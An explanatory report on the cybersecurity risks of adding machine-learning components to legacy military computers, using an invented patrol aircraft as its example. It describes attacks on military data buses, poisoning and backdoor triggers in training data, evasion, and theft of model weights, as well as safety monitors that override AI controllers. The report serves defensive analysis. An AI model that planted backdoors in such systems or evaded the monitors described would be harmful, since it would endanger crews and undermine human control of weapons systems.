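# Cybersecurity risks of adding AI software to legacy military computer systems

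## Old military computers and the reasons for adding machine learning

A legacy system is a military computer system that remains in service long after engineers designed its hardware and software. Bombers, warships, missile silos and satellite control stations contain such systems. Armed forces are now adding machine-learning software to them, often by installing a modern processor that exchanges data with the old computer. The old computer is the host system. The AI component is the added model and the software libraries, drivers and processor it needs to run.

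Each addition enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could put data in, take data out or change the system's behaviour. Most public evidence on how well weapons resist cyberattacks comes from the United States, largely from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, and the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Britain and other NATO members also operate old equipment but publish much less about its weaknesses.

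### Why the old computers stay

According to the U.S. Air Force's *B-52H Stratofortress* fact sheet, the United States received its B-52H bombers between May 1961 and October 1962 and expects to fly them through 2050. The youngest would then be 88 years old. Of the 102 built, 76 were still in service in 2025, according to a count published by DVIDS, the military's media service. Any change to the type therefore requires dozens of separate installations on aircraft that are still needed for flying.

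The military keeps old equipment in service partly because replacements arrive slowly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, reports that major programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes how delays to the KC-46 tanker aircraft force the Air Force to spend billions extending the life of the KC-135, which was last built in 1965. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled a new ground control system for the GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion, and it will enhance the existing one instead. Money spent on an old system is then unavailable for its replacement, which GAO calls a vicious cycle.

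Certification slows updates further. A software fault in an aircraft or a missile can kill people, so engineers must test each change against everything it affects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) quotes officials of one program who were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed systems could receive updates only when they returned to particular locations.

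Most of these computers are "rugged", and many people describe them as "air-gapped". A rugged computer has seals against moisture and dust, an enclosure that carries heat away, and parts that tolerate shock, vibration and wide temperature swings. These features do not protect it from flaws in its software. The processor is often an ordinary commercial one. An engineer quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artificial intelligence drives military rugged computing* (2026) says that managing heat and power now takes more work than the processing itself.

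An air gap is the absence of any connection between a system and outside networks. It does not isolate the system completely, because people still have to move maps, mission plans and updates across it. GAO identified USB devices and compact discs as ways in, along with radio and radar receivers, which are designed to take in outside signals. In tests during fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical mission disruptions.

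### What machine learning adds

In this invented example, an air force flies 40 maritime patrol aircraft built in the 1980s. Each has a mission computer that combines sensor data and manages displays, navigation and weapons. The onboard devices exchange data through a data bus, which consists of shared wiring and message rules. The air force is now fitting each aircraft with a graphics-processor card, a circuit board whose chip performs many multiplications at once. The card classifies the ships in images from the aircraft's camera by type, using a model that a contractor trained on 5,000 labelled images. The air force wants the upgrade to stay in service for 25 years.

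A computer stores each image as a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour. The model combines these with other numbers, called model weights, through layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score for each class of ship. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct label, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times over the 5,000 images. The result is a file that often contains millions of weights. Inference means using this file on new images, normally without changing the weights.

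The model is trained on the ground, probably on the contractor's machines, and runs in the air. An attacker can therefore corrupt it years before the aircraft takes off. The rule that separates a frigate from a tanker is learned in training, not written by a programmer, and is spread across the model's weights, so an engineer cannot check it by reading it like conventional code.

Ship recognition is a natural first use because the sensors collect more than crews can study. According to the U.S. Air Force, two B-52s can monitor 140,000 square miles of ocean in two hours. Models can also recognise radio signals, much as the patrol aircraft's model recognises ships in pictures. One supplier quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics describes a receiver that could tell a walkie-talkie from a microwave oven, or a Chinese waveform from an American one. For decision support, some of the supplier's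 customers put AI processors into backpack equipment that predicts where threats will come from and recommends responses.

Maintenance prediction draws less attention. A model learns which patterns in vibration, temperature and repair records tend to precede a failure, and flags a part before it breaks. Language-model assistants, which answer questions in ordinary prose, can help a mechanic search a manual or a staff officer summarise reports. Both uses need access to records that an enemy would like to read or alter, even though they seem remote from weapons.

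In a December 2025 exercise, soldiers fitted "emerging AI-enabled tools" to Stryker armoured vehicles, according to an Army photo caption published with a GAO report on contractors' cybersecurity. Since November 2025, Pentagon policy has also been to speed up the use of commercial technology.

### Processors that age faster than platforms

Many of these military applications use Jetson modules, small commercial computers from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Military & Aerospace Electronics dates the Jetson Orin generation to 2022–2024 and its successor, Thor, to 2025. A supplier quoted in the article puts Orin at about 300 trillion operations per second and Thor at more than 2,000 trillion. Manufacturers may keep selling an older module for some years after a new one appears, so these dates do not show when a customer could last buy a spare. The pace is still awkward for a military buyer, because if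 a new generation came every three years, about eight would appear during the service life of the invented patrol aircraft.

Standard slots and connectors are a partial remedy because they let a technician replace one card with another. OpenVPX, a common standard for rugged computers, has been in use since about 2010. In its 2026 assessment, GAO found that 13 of 19 major programs and 16 of 23 faster-track ones expected to use modular designs with open interfaces. The B-52's engine replacement program, which also adds new cockpit displays, had neither begun nor documented such an approach. Even if a new card fits, it may need different drivers and a newly converted copy of the classifier, and small differences in arithmetic can change the classifier's output, so the fleet's owner has to test it again.

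Old parts are hard to keep secure even without AI. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, judged the tracking of obsolete and vulnerable microelectronic parts "insufficient", according to Defense Daily's *DSB Finds Shortcomings In Protecting Weapons Systems From Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The board also found that protection plans written when the Pentagon buys a weapon do not carry over well to the years of upkeep. Operation and support during those years make up about 70 percent of a system's lifetime cost, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026).

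That audit also describes a remotely controlled gun mount for Army vehicles with about 30 years of service left. The Army had a software update that would fix one of the mount's main maintenance problems and, GAO estimated, save more than $130 million, but had not installed it on every unit. A security fix with no visible benefit may be delayed even longer.

### What auditors found before AI arrived

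GAO published its first report devoted to cybersecurity in weapons purchasing in October 2018. Its auditors read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons and interviewed officials from nine program offices, the teams that buy and manage a weapon. They chose the nine to cover each service and several kinds of equipment, so the interviews are illustrative rather than a statistical sample. Military teams played the attacker in the tests. Nearly every major program that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to endanger its mission.

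The attacks rarely required much skill. One team of two entered a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a test official told GAO that such timings mean little when a determined enemy has months to attack. Several systems ran commercial or open-source software with its default password, which testers looked up on the internet. One system limited what each user could do, but its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in them. An AI card added to such a system might be able to read the same messages.

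Operators often failed to notice test attacks. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators did not suspect interference because unexplained crashes were normal. In another case, an intrusion alarm worked but was red so constantly that people ignored it. Program offices had also left known vulnerabilities open. In one case, they had fixed only 1 of the 20 found in an earlier assessment.

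Some program officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received design details an enemy would lack. Test organisations and the National Security Agency answered that an enemy does not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information substitutes for what an enemy could learn by spying over a long period. Their argument is stronger, because most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, one team got only 41 hours, and the testers generally imitated opponents of low to moderate skill.

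The 2018 review mainly concerned weapons under development, so its findings do not directly cover the legacy fleet. GAO nevertheless concluded that the Pentagon "likely has an entire generation of systems" built without adequate thought for cybersecurity. Some had never undergone a mock attack because they entered service before such tests were common. Others went untested because officials feared that a test would interfere with operations. This fear had some basis, since in the tests on weapons under development, scanning alone shut down parts of some systems, and one team had to stop for safety reasons.

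GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) looked for part of the cause in the contracts for five programs: a radar, an anti-jamming device, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three of the contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the government signed them. The auditors could not fully assess the other two, one because its requirements were classified and one because its first contract covered only an early phase. Physical requirements were far more detailed. One contract specified how much vibration the equipment must withstand on jet and propeller aircraft, and had clauses on dust, sand and fungus. Contractors told GAO that requests for bids often just asked them to "be cyber resilient", which doesn't specify what to build or test.

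The sample is small, and all five programs signed their first contracts in 2015 and 2016, before the services issued detailed guidance. All five reported running or planning security tests during development, an improvement on earlier practice. But the contracting problem has persisted. The Army published guidance in March 2022, while the Navy told GAO in May 2026 that it expected to finish instructions for itself and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028.

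Later evidence is mixed. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. Survivability also covers missiles and other physical threats, but the office attributed the failures mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. It also said its evidence was limited partly because some networks were off limits to testers. Oversight may now be weakening, as Legis1 summarises a June 2026 GAO finding that staff cuts have reduced the test office's capacity to oversee 173 programs.

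GAO's July 2026 assessment found that fewer major programs than a year earlier had completed cybersecurity assessments before the milestones those assessments should inform. Four of the 19 faster-track programs had done so or planned to. Most programs also lacked a strategy for zero trust, a security approach that verifies every user, device and message instead of trusting whatever is inside a boundary. Some said they lacked one because their system had no network connection, a reason auditors had questioned eight years earlier.

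### Inherited, new and combined risks

A legacy military computer with added AI has three kinds of risk: those from the old computer, those from the AI component, and those that exist only because the two are connected. Distinguishing them is central because the source of a problem determines who can fix it. For example, replacing the AI model will not encrypt the old computer's messages, nor will a better password correct a model that has learned the wrong thing.

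In the hypothetical patrol aircraft, forgotten passwords and unpatched software in the mission computer would be inherited risks, present whether or not the air force bought the card. The model adds new risks. In a data poisoning attack, someone could tamper with the 5,000 training images so that the model misbehaves. The tampering might leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In an evasion attack, an enemy could leave the model unchanged but alter its input, perhaps by painting a ship, so that the model gives a wrong answer.

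Connecting the card to the aircraft creates further problems. The designers of the 1980s data bus assumed that the devices on it could be trusted, and the card adds a large body of modern commercial software to the bus. A model that must learn new classes of ship needs regular updates, which give an attacker more chances to get malicious code across the air gap than a mission computer whose software hardly ever changes. And if the mission computer accepts any correctly formatted message, a wrong guess by the model can appear on the crew's display looking as reliable as a radar contact.

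## Mapping what the AI component can reach

Before anyone installs an AI component, an engineer has to work out what it can reach and who can reach it. The result is a list of interfaces, the points where data, commands or software pass between two devices or between a device and a person.

The list starts with the host system alone. For each interface, the engineer writes down what passes through it and in which direction, who has physical access to it, and what the receiving device does with unexpected input. Old design documents are a starting point, but the equipment may not match them. *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (Trask, Movit et al., 2024) reports that a real cockpit warning unit transmitted more messages than its standard indicated, and that this is not uncommon. The engineer therefore also has to record traffic on the aircraft,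 preferably on several of them, because 40 aircraft that mechanics have repaired for four decades may no longer be identical.

The map then covers the paths that the AI component adds. The new cable to the data bus is easy to see, but the card's operating system and drivers (the programs it uses to control hardware) are easier to overlook. A commercial board often has network ports that nobody plans to use. The card also needs images from the camera and a way for technicians to load software and read logs. If the air force wants to retrain the model, it must also copy new images off the aircraft and load new model weights onto it.

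*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), by two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, offers a checklist for this step. It divides the attack surface of an AI system into the models, the data, the software frameworks, the environment in which the model runs, and the hardware. The environment category includes converting a model from the large computers that trained it to a smaller processor. An engineer might consider this conversion routine, but it gives someone another chance to alter the model.

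Finally, the engineer traces chains of interfaces. If a technician plugs the same laptop into the card on Monday and the mission computer on Tuesday, the laptop connects the two, even though no wiring diagram shows the connection.

### How devices talk on a 1980s data bus

Suppose the invented patrol aircraft's data bus follows MIL-STD-1553, an American military standard first published in 1973. The version in use dates from 1978. *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (Stan, Elovici and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the most widely used standard of its kind in military aviation, used in aircraft including the F-15, F-16 and F-35 fighters and the Apache helicopter. The bus carries one million bits per second over shared wiring, with a second set of wires as a backup.

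One device, the bus controller, starts every exchange. Up to 31 others, called remote terminals, transmit only in response to the controller's commands. In the patrol aircraft, the mission computer is the controller, while the radar, the crew's display and the new card are terminals. Some buses also have a monitor, which records traffic and never transmits.

Messages consist of 20-bit words. Three bits mark the start of a word, 16 hold its content and one helps to detect errors. If the mission computer wants the latest ship classification from the card, which has address 12, the exchange runs as follows:

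1. The controller sends a command word. Its 16 content bits hold the address (12), a bit that means "transmit", the number of a storage area inside the card (say, 3) and the number of data words wanted (say, 4).
2. Every device on the bus receives this command, but only terminal 12 should act on it.
3. The card replies with a status word, which contains its own address and some error flags. Four data words follow, perhaps for the ship's class, the model's score, the bearing and the range.
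4. The controller checks the form and number of the words. It then sends the display a "receive" command followed by the data, and the display returns a status word to confirm that they arrived.

The controller repeats a fixed schedule of these exchanges, typically every 40 to 640 milliseconds. The schedule includes urgent data, such as data for the control surfaces, more often than other data.

A receiver cannot verify from these words who sent them. A command word contains the recipient's address but not the sender's. A status word contains the sender's address, but any device that can transmit could put a different one there. Each word also has a parity bit, which makes its count of ones odd so that a receiver can tell when electrical noise has flipped a single bit. A false message with correct parity passes this check. The words are unencrypted, so every device on the bus can read all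 of them.

The bus is also too slow to carry the camera's images. Only 16 of every 20 bits carry content, so even an otherwise idle bus could move at most 800,000 bits of content per second. One uncompressed black-and-white image of a million pixels, at eight bits per pixel, would take 10 seconds. The camera therefore needs its own link to the card, which is one more interface to list on the map.

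### Attacks on real bus hardware

Most published experiments on MIL-STD-1553, an American standard, come from outside the United States. They focus on detecting attacks because few people expect anyone to replace the bus. Lounis, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *A Review and Analysis of Attack Vectors on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus*, judge that rebuilding its security from scratch would be too expensive and very complex.

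Stan and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University connected three PCs through real bus hardware and simulated two aircraft systems, one with 19 components and one with four. In each, they gave the attacker control of a terminal that could also act as a bus controller. In the larger system, this terminal waited for a gap in the timetable and sent false data that overwrote the real data another terminal had just supplied. In the smaller one, it waited until the user started a special operation, then made the operation fail. In one test it posed as the controller and broadcast false data, and in another it flooded the bus with commands until messages collided.

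The team also built a detector that learns the message schedule by counting, during training, how often each message follows another and at what interval. In use, it flags any pair of messages less probable than the rarest pair in its training data. After about four seconds of training, it flagged all 3,432 attack messages and none of the 18,919 legitimate ones. On recordings from a real military system, false alarms fell to zero or nearly zero after three to five seconds of training. Each recording lasted less than a minute and a half and none contained attacks, so this test did not measure detection on a working platform.

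The detector checks the order and timing of messages but ignores the content of the data words. The researchers acknowledge that it will probably miss a terminal that sends false data in its own slot at the right moment. This limitation matters for an AI component because a patrol aircraft's card with a corrupted model would still answer on schedule, but with the wrong class of ship.

Another Ben-Gurion team, Levy, Maman and colleagues (2022), tried to close some of the gaps in *AnoMili*. They built two testbeds, each with a real bus and six physical devices, and separated two situations that call for different defences. In one, someone attaches an extra device to the bus. Any new device slightly changes the bus's electrical resistance and capacitance, and therefore the shape of every signal on it. The system used these changes to detect the added device in every test, even when the device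 only listened.

In the other situation, the attacker takes over a device that belongs on the bus, such as an AI card. Levy and colleagues simulated six such attacks. In one, a hijacked navigation system sent a false position to the cockpit display just after the weapons system reported that it was ready to fire. A hijacked controller reset the weapons system, and in another test leaked secret data by sending coded commands to the aircraft's lights. The team's detector found every malicious message, and it raised no false alarms when the researchers trained and tested it on the same testbed. But this detector also doesn't examine the content of the data words. It caught the false position because of the number of data words in the message, so a false position of the normal length, sent at the normal time, might have gone undetected.

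In *Targeted Detection for Attacks on the MIL-STD-1553 Bus*, Rogers and Rasmussen (2023) argue that such machine-learning detectors are needlessly complicated. They used rules already built into the protocol to detect a false bus controller with 100 percent accuracy, and its standard error flags to detect false replies from terminals. They also note that a single malicious message can disable a terminal or engage a weapon.

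A third approach identifies each transmitter by small manufacturing differences that show up in its voltage. Babir (2025), in *Use of Hardware Fingerprinting for Intrusion Detection in Avionics Systems*, tested it at Middle East Technical University in Turkey, in a laboratory that reproduces the electronics of a real helicopter. Four methods identified every transmitter correctly, but they had been trained on the intruder's signals, which a defender cannot count on having. The best method trained only on legitimate devices caught all 120 intruder signals and wrongly flagged 7 of 12,000 legitimate ones. At the roughly 440 messages per second in the quieter of the two real recordings from the 2017 Israeli study, that error rate would produce a false alarm about every four seconds.

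Babir also points out that a hijacked legitimate device keeps its own voltage signature, so signature checks and tests for added hardware both miss it. That leaves only detectors that examine message order and timing, so none of these methods would reliably catch an AI card that sends false answers in the correct format and on time.

ARINC 429, the equivalent standard for airliners, dates from the late 1970s and also lacks encryption and authentication. Military versions of airliners use it too. One transmitter sends to at most 20 receivers over its own pair of wires, and a reply requires a separate pair. Trask and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, connected a flight simulator to a real ground-proximity warning unit and a real cockpit display. They simulated an approach to Dulles airport near Washington in heavy cloud. When the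 aircraft crossed a set line, a relay disconnected the warning unit and connected a commercial bus tester, which replayed real terrain warnings the team had recorded earlier.

The display switches to its terrain map whenever a warning arrives, so a constant stream of warnings kept the pilot from seeing the navigation map. The only in-flight remedy the team knew of was to restart the display twice. The display accepted signals from both the tester and the warning unit, even though the tester's voltage changed less than a fifth as fast, a difference easily visible on an oscilloscope. The attack required someone to install hardware on the aircraft beforehand. It shows what an attacker can do on a bus that lacks authentication, but not how hard it is to gain access to the bus.

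### Why designers accepted this, and what a modern card changes

For decades, the hard part of attacking an aircraft's MIL-STD-1553 data bus was getting access to it. According to Lounis and colleagues, many engineers in the early 1970s found it inconceivable that anyone would attack a computer at high altitude. A guarded hangar and a fixed set of simple devices were a reasonable substitute for authentication. Designers did think about secrecy, mainly to keep classified data apart from unclassified data, and the guidance that accompanies the standard discusses encryption and stray electromagnetic signals. Stan and colleagues still expect most attacks on the bus to come from states, because the attacker needs access to the aircraft or to something that feeds data into it.

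The protection of an air gap was already weakening before AI. The Canadian paper *Anomaly Detection for the MIL-STD-1553B Multiplex Data Bus Using an LSTM Autoencoder*, by Lachine, Harlow and Roberge, reports that aircraft systems once thought air-gapped are becoming more vulnerable as modernisation connects them to networks on the ground.

A graphics-processor card weakens it further, because the card's commercial software and regular updates could bring an attacker's code aboard without anyone entering the hangar. An attacker who controls the card can program it to send anything its bus interface allows, whereas a 1980s sensor with a small fixed program gives an attacker far fewer options. What the interface allows depends partly on which one the air force buys. In the 2017 Israeli testbed, the controller, the monitor and the attacker all used the same model of commercial interface, and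 software set each one's role. If the patrol aircraft's card had that kind of interface, an attacker might be able to turn the card from a terminal into a second controller.

### What an attacker might want

Some attackers would want control of the AI component only so that they could attack the host system from it, which security specialists call pivoting. The model itself is irrelevant to such an attacker. The classifier might go on recognising ships correctly while other software on the card sends false commands to the radar. The bus experiments mainly measure this danger.

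Another aim is to corrupt the model's outputs. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers are moving towards this goal and away from traditional ones such as pivoting. An attacker could make the model less accurate, slow it down or overwhelm its users with false detections. In the patrol aircraft, making the model report a hundred frigates that don't exist might help an enemy as much as hiding a real one. Smith and Ingram cite academic work and demonstrations, not a count of incidents, so their argument is better evidence of what attackers can do than of what they usually do.

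They also maintain that ordinary intrusion is often a more practical way to corrupt outputs than an evasion attack that relies on mathematically calculated changes to an image. For example, someone with access to the card could alter the step that adjusts an image's brightness before the model receives it. As they note, this holds only if the attacker already has access. Such access is hard to get on a military aircraft, whereas a foreign navy could try to fool the model by repainting its own ships, which requires no access to the aircraft.

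A third kind of attacker wants to steal the model or its data. With a copy of the weights, an enemy could test disguises in private until one worked. The training images could reveal which ships the air force has photographed and how clearly. Even without stealing the images, an attacker who can query the model may be able to tell whether a particular picture was among them, because models tend to give higher scores to images they trained on. Smith and Ingram also describe an experiment in which researchers with physical access to a computer copied entire models by reading the unencrypted traffic between the computer's main and graphics processors. Each of the 40 aircraft would carry a copy of the weights, so losing one aircraft could expose the model.

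The data bus is a poor route for stealing a model's weights. Stan and colleagues discuss a theoretical method, which its inventor did not test on hardware, for hiding information in tiny delays before a terminal's replies. Each message could pass at most three bits to another compromised device, so a terminal that replied 50 times per second would leak at most 150 bits per second. At that rate, a 10-megabyte file of weights would take about six days of continuous flying, but a ship's coordinates would take less than a second. The card's maintenance port and the contractor's computers therefore deserve more attention as routes for stealing weights, while the bus deserves more attention as a route for stealing mission data.

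### A catalogue of attacks on AI

Engineers can find some of these possibilities in ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI. It is maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces the catalogue to a 2020 project with Microsoft and others, and dates a recent release to May 2026. ATLAS separates tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, from techniques, which are ways to achieve them. For instance, an attacker whose goal is to steal a model might use the technique of sending it thousands of queries to build a copy. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in September 2025. CyberDefenders now counts 16 tactics.

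Each technique in ATLAS rests on published research or a documented incident. Since September 2025, the catalogue has also graded this evidence, so readers can tell when a technique has worked only in research. The grades help an engineer with limited time decide which of 66 techniques to examine first. They are less helpful for judging what a hostile state might do. A military that suffers such an attack may well keep it secret, so a technique's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety.

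The AI-specific catalogue covers the corruption of outputs and the theft of models better than it covers moving from the AI component into an old computer. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers ordinary intrusions. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its October 2026 release added both AI-related techniques and accounts of attacks on American water utilities. ATT&CK is organised around business networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems, so the patrol aircraft's engineer would still have to add the data bus by hand, using studies like those from Israel and Oxford.

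MITRE is also turning ATLAS entries into software that imitates attacks, so that defenders can practise against them. MITRE (2026) reports that the first scenarios included attacks on organisations' chatbots. Those chatbot attacks would help test a language-model assistant for mechanics, but not a ship classifier.

### The map for the patrol aircraft

This table lists the fictional aircraft's interfaces before and after the upgrade. The last column gives the attacker's goal that each change helps most.

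| Interface | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade | Aim it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bus | The mission computer exchanges messages with long-established terminals | The card becomes a terminal and receives all traffic | Entering the host |
| Onboard software | Small programs that rarely change | The card adds an operating system, drivers and libraries | Entering the host |
| Network ports | None | The card has one, which the air force must disable or guard | Entering the host |
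| Maintenance access | Technicians load mission plans and read fault records | They also load model weights and read the card's logs | Entering the host; theft |
| Camera | Images go to the crew's display | A second link carries them to the card | Corrupting outputs |
| Crew's display | Radar contacts and camera images | The model's ship labels appear as well | Corrupting outputs |
| Data entering from outside | Occasional updates from the aircraft's manufacturer | New weights arrive after each retraining | Corrupting outputs |
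| Data leaving the aircraft | Mission recordings go to the squadron | Selected images also go to the contractor | Theft |
| Radio and radar receivers | They take in signals from outside | The hardware is unchanged, but the card can read their reports on the bus | Theft |

The upgrade changes the contractor's position more than that of any piece of equipment. The company previously had no regular connection with the aircraft, but it now receives images from the fleet and sends back files that determine what the crew sees, so the map should include its offices.

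An engineer could also read the table as a list of open decisions. The network port is there because the board's maker included one, and the air force may be able to buy a version without it. The card can read radar reports only because it sits on the main bus. If the card needs nothing from the radar, a separate connection to the mission computer would remove that access.

### When the card might add little risk

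A program office could reply that this exaggerates the danger, because a card that only receives pictures and returns a short label adds little risk to an aircraft whose mission computer already has many old weaknesses. The argument is sound in principle, and the ARINC 429 research offers some support for it. Trask and colleagues note that software alone cannot turn a receiver on that bus into a transmitter, because the wiring does not permit it. An attacker who fully controlled a receive-only card could read the traffic but not send messages to the rest of the aircraft over that connection.

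A classifier still has to send its answer somewhere, so isolating it protects the system only if three conditions hold. First, something outside the card's own software must limit what the card can transmit. Levy and colleagues built such a limit into the bus hardware, using a filter that checks the sender's address in each outgoing message against a list of those the device may use. The filter blocked every impersonation attempt in their tests, but it requires modifying the hardware of each device it restrains. Second, the mission computer must reject malformed or impossible answers, since a device that does not check its input may crash on bad data. Third, the isolation must extend to maintenance, because a shared laptop or memory stick would reconnect the card to systems that the wiring separates it from.

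If all these conditions hold, and an engineer has confirmed them on the aircraft rather than from the drawings, the card gives an attacker little help in reaching the host. Where the model runs largely determines how easy the conditions are to meet. Isolation protects much less against corrupted outputs. The filter checks a message's sender but not its accuracy, so a perfectly isolated card can still label a warship as a fishing boat. The harm depends on how the crew and the mission computer use the label.

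## Choosing where the model runs and what it may control

After mapping the interfaces, an engineer chooses which computer will run the model. This choice can remove some of an attacker's routes into the host system. A separate choice about what the crew and the aircraft do with the model's output limits the harm a wrong answer can cause.

### Five places to run the model

The table compares the main options. None of them makes the model more accurate, so an attacker could still corrupt its outputs in every case.

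| Placement | Attack paths it closes | Attack paths it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computer that only listens to the data bus | False commands and data from the AI component | Reading bus traffic; maintenance access | A second screen for the crew |
| One-way link | All traffic against the permitted direction | Harmful data in the permitted direction; maintenance access | No confirmation that data arrived |
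| Card in a shared chassis | None by itself | Access to neighbouring cards; maintenance access | Power, cooling and perhaps a new chassis |
| Partition or container on the mission computer | Added cables and ports | A break-out into the mission computer | A modern mission computer and new safety tests |
| Processing off the aircraft | Intrusion through an onboard AI component; theft of model weights from a lost aircraft | The ground computers; any radio link | Delay, or no help in flight |

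A computer that only listens to the bus acts as a bus monitor. The hardware has to enforce this limit, because software can turn a monitor into a terminal or a controller on some commercial interfaces. An interface without a transmitter prevents this. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written by the American civilian cybersecurity agency with the Pentagon and three other bodies, describes similar passive taps for industrial networks. These taps copy traffic without adding any load.

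On the patrol aircraft, a listen-only computer could not send its labels to the crew's display, so it would need its own screen. It could still read mission data worth stealing.

A data diode lets data through in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre, a light sensor at the other and no return path, so no software command can reverse it. The engineer has to choose the direction. If data can flow only from the aircraft to the AI card, an attacker who controls the card can read what arrives but cannot send commands to the aircraft. If data can flow only from the card to the aircraft, the attacker cannot read radar reports but can send false labels. According to CISA, industrial systems mostly push data out and keep inbound connections to a minimum.

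The controller on a MIL-STD-1553 bus needs replies from its terminals, which a one-way diode cannot return, so the diode has to sit behind a small translator that sends them. The receiving side also cannot request a lost message again, so the sender has to repeat anything important.

A card in a shared chassis plugs into a backplane, a circuit board whose connectors join all the cards. Open standards such as OpenVPX make the card easier to replace but don't isolate it. Some backplanes use PCI Express, a fast connection that lets one card read and write another's memory directly unless the host's memory-protection hardware prevents it. Without that protection, an attacker who controls the card might bypass the bus and its message format. The patrol aircraft's original chassis also predates OpenVPX by more than 20 years, so the air force would have to install a new chassis to use the standard.

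A partition is a fixed share of a computer's memory and processor time. The operating system enforces it, so a faulty program cannot overwrite programs in other partitions or use up their processor time. A container is a lighter alternative that packages a program with its libraries. All the containers on a computer share the core of one operating system, and a flaw in that core could let an attacker escape from a container. In September 2020 the U.S. Air Force used Kubernetes, a program that manages containers, to run machine-learning software on four computers aboard a U-2, a spy plane that first flew in 1955. The Air Force reported no harm to the aircraft's flight or mission systems. The flight is good evidence that containers can work on an old aircraft, but it did little to show that they would stop a determined attacker.

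The patrol aircraft's mission computer is too slow for either arrangement. If the classifier needs five billion arithmetic operations per image and the computer performs a million per second, classifying one image would take about 83 minutes. A replacement computer could run the model in a partition, but an attacker who broke out of the partition would already be inside the computer that manages the weapons.

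The squadron could instead run the classifier on the ground. Analysing recordings after landing requires no new equipment on the aircraft, but it gives the crew no help during the flight. Sending images by radio brings the answer sooner, but a link that carries a million bits per second would take eight seconds to send each uncompressed million-pixel image. An enemy might also jam the link, and an attacker could try to use the inbound connection that returns the label to the aircraft.

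Nine agencies from seven countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, favour moving data to the AI over giving the AI access to the equipment. Their joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), recommends sending data one way out of the control network and allowing no persistent access into it. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The guidance is voluntary and its readers are mainly civilian operators, who can often wait for an answer. A patrol crew usually cannot wait, but a mechanic can, so a model that predicts part failures could run at the base on exported records, and so could a language-model assistant that searches manuals.

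### From advice to control

In December 2020 the U.S. Air Force gave a program called ARTUµ control of a U-2's radar during a training flight in California. Its developers had adapted it from MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and trained it in more than half a million simulated runs. ARTUµ searched for simulated missile launchers while the pilot watched for hostile aircraft. Both needed the radar, and ARTUµ decided how to divide it, with no override for the pilot. In a real war, a bad decision about the radar could have left the pilot unaware of an approaching fighter, but ARTUµ could not have crashed the U-2 because the pilot still flew it.

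A model has much more authority on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test flight-control software. In September 2023, machine-learning software flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, said they had not needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also automatically returns control to the pilot if the software exceeds set limits.

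Human supervision works better for a test flight than over a 25-year service life, and some failures develop too fast for a person to react. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance automates part of the safety pilot's job. A simple, trusted monitor checks the complex controller's commands and overrides them before the system leaves safe limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes it as a filter between the controller and the machine. Engineers design the filter separately from the controller, so they could replace an AI model without redesigning the part that guarantees safety.

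*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses a standard description of the machine's motion:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$$

Here $x$ is the state, a list of numbers such as height and speed, and $u$ is the command. The equation gives the rate at which the state changes, partly by itself and partly in response to the command. The engineer then chooses a function $h$ that measures how much room is left, and defines the safe set as

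$$S = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

The filter repeats these steps many times per second:

1. The AI model proposes a command, $u_{\rm des}$.
2. The monitor reads the current state from trusted sensors and predicts the state $x'$ that would result by the next check if it let the command through.
3. If $h(x') \ge 0$, the switching rule passes the command on unchanged, so the actual command $u_{\rm act}$ equals $u_{\rm des}$.
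4. If $h(x') < 0$, the rule sends the command of a simple backup controller instead. The backup stays in charge until the model's commands are safe again.

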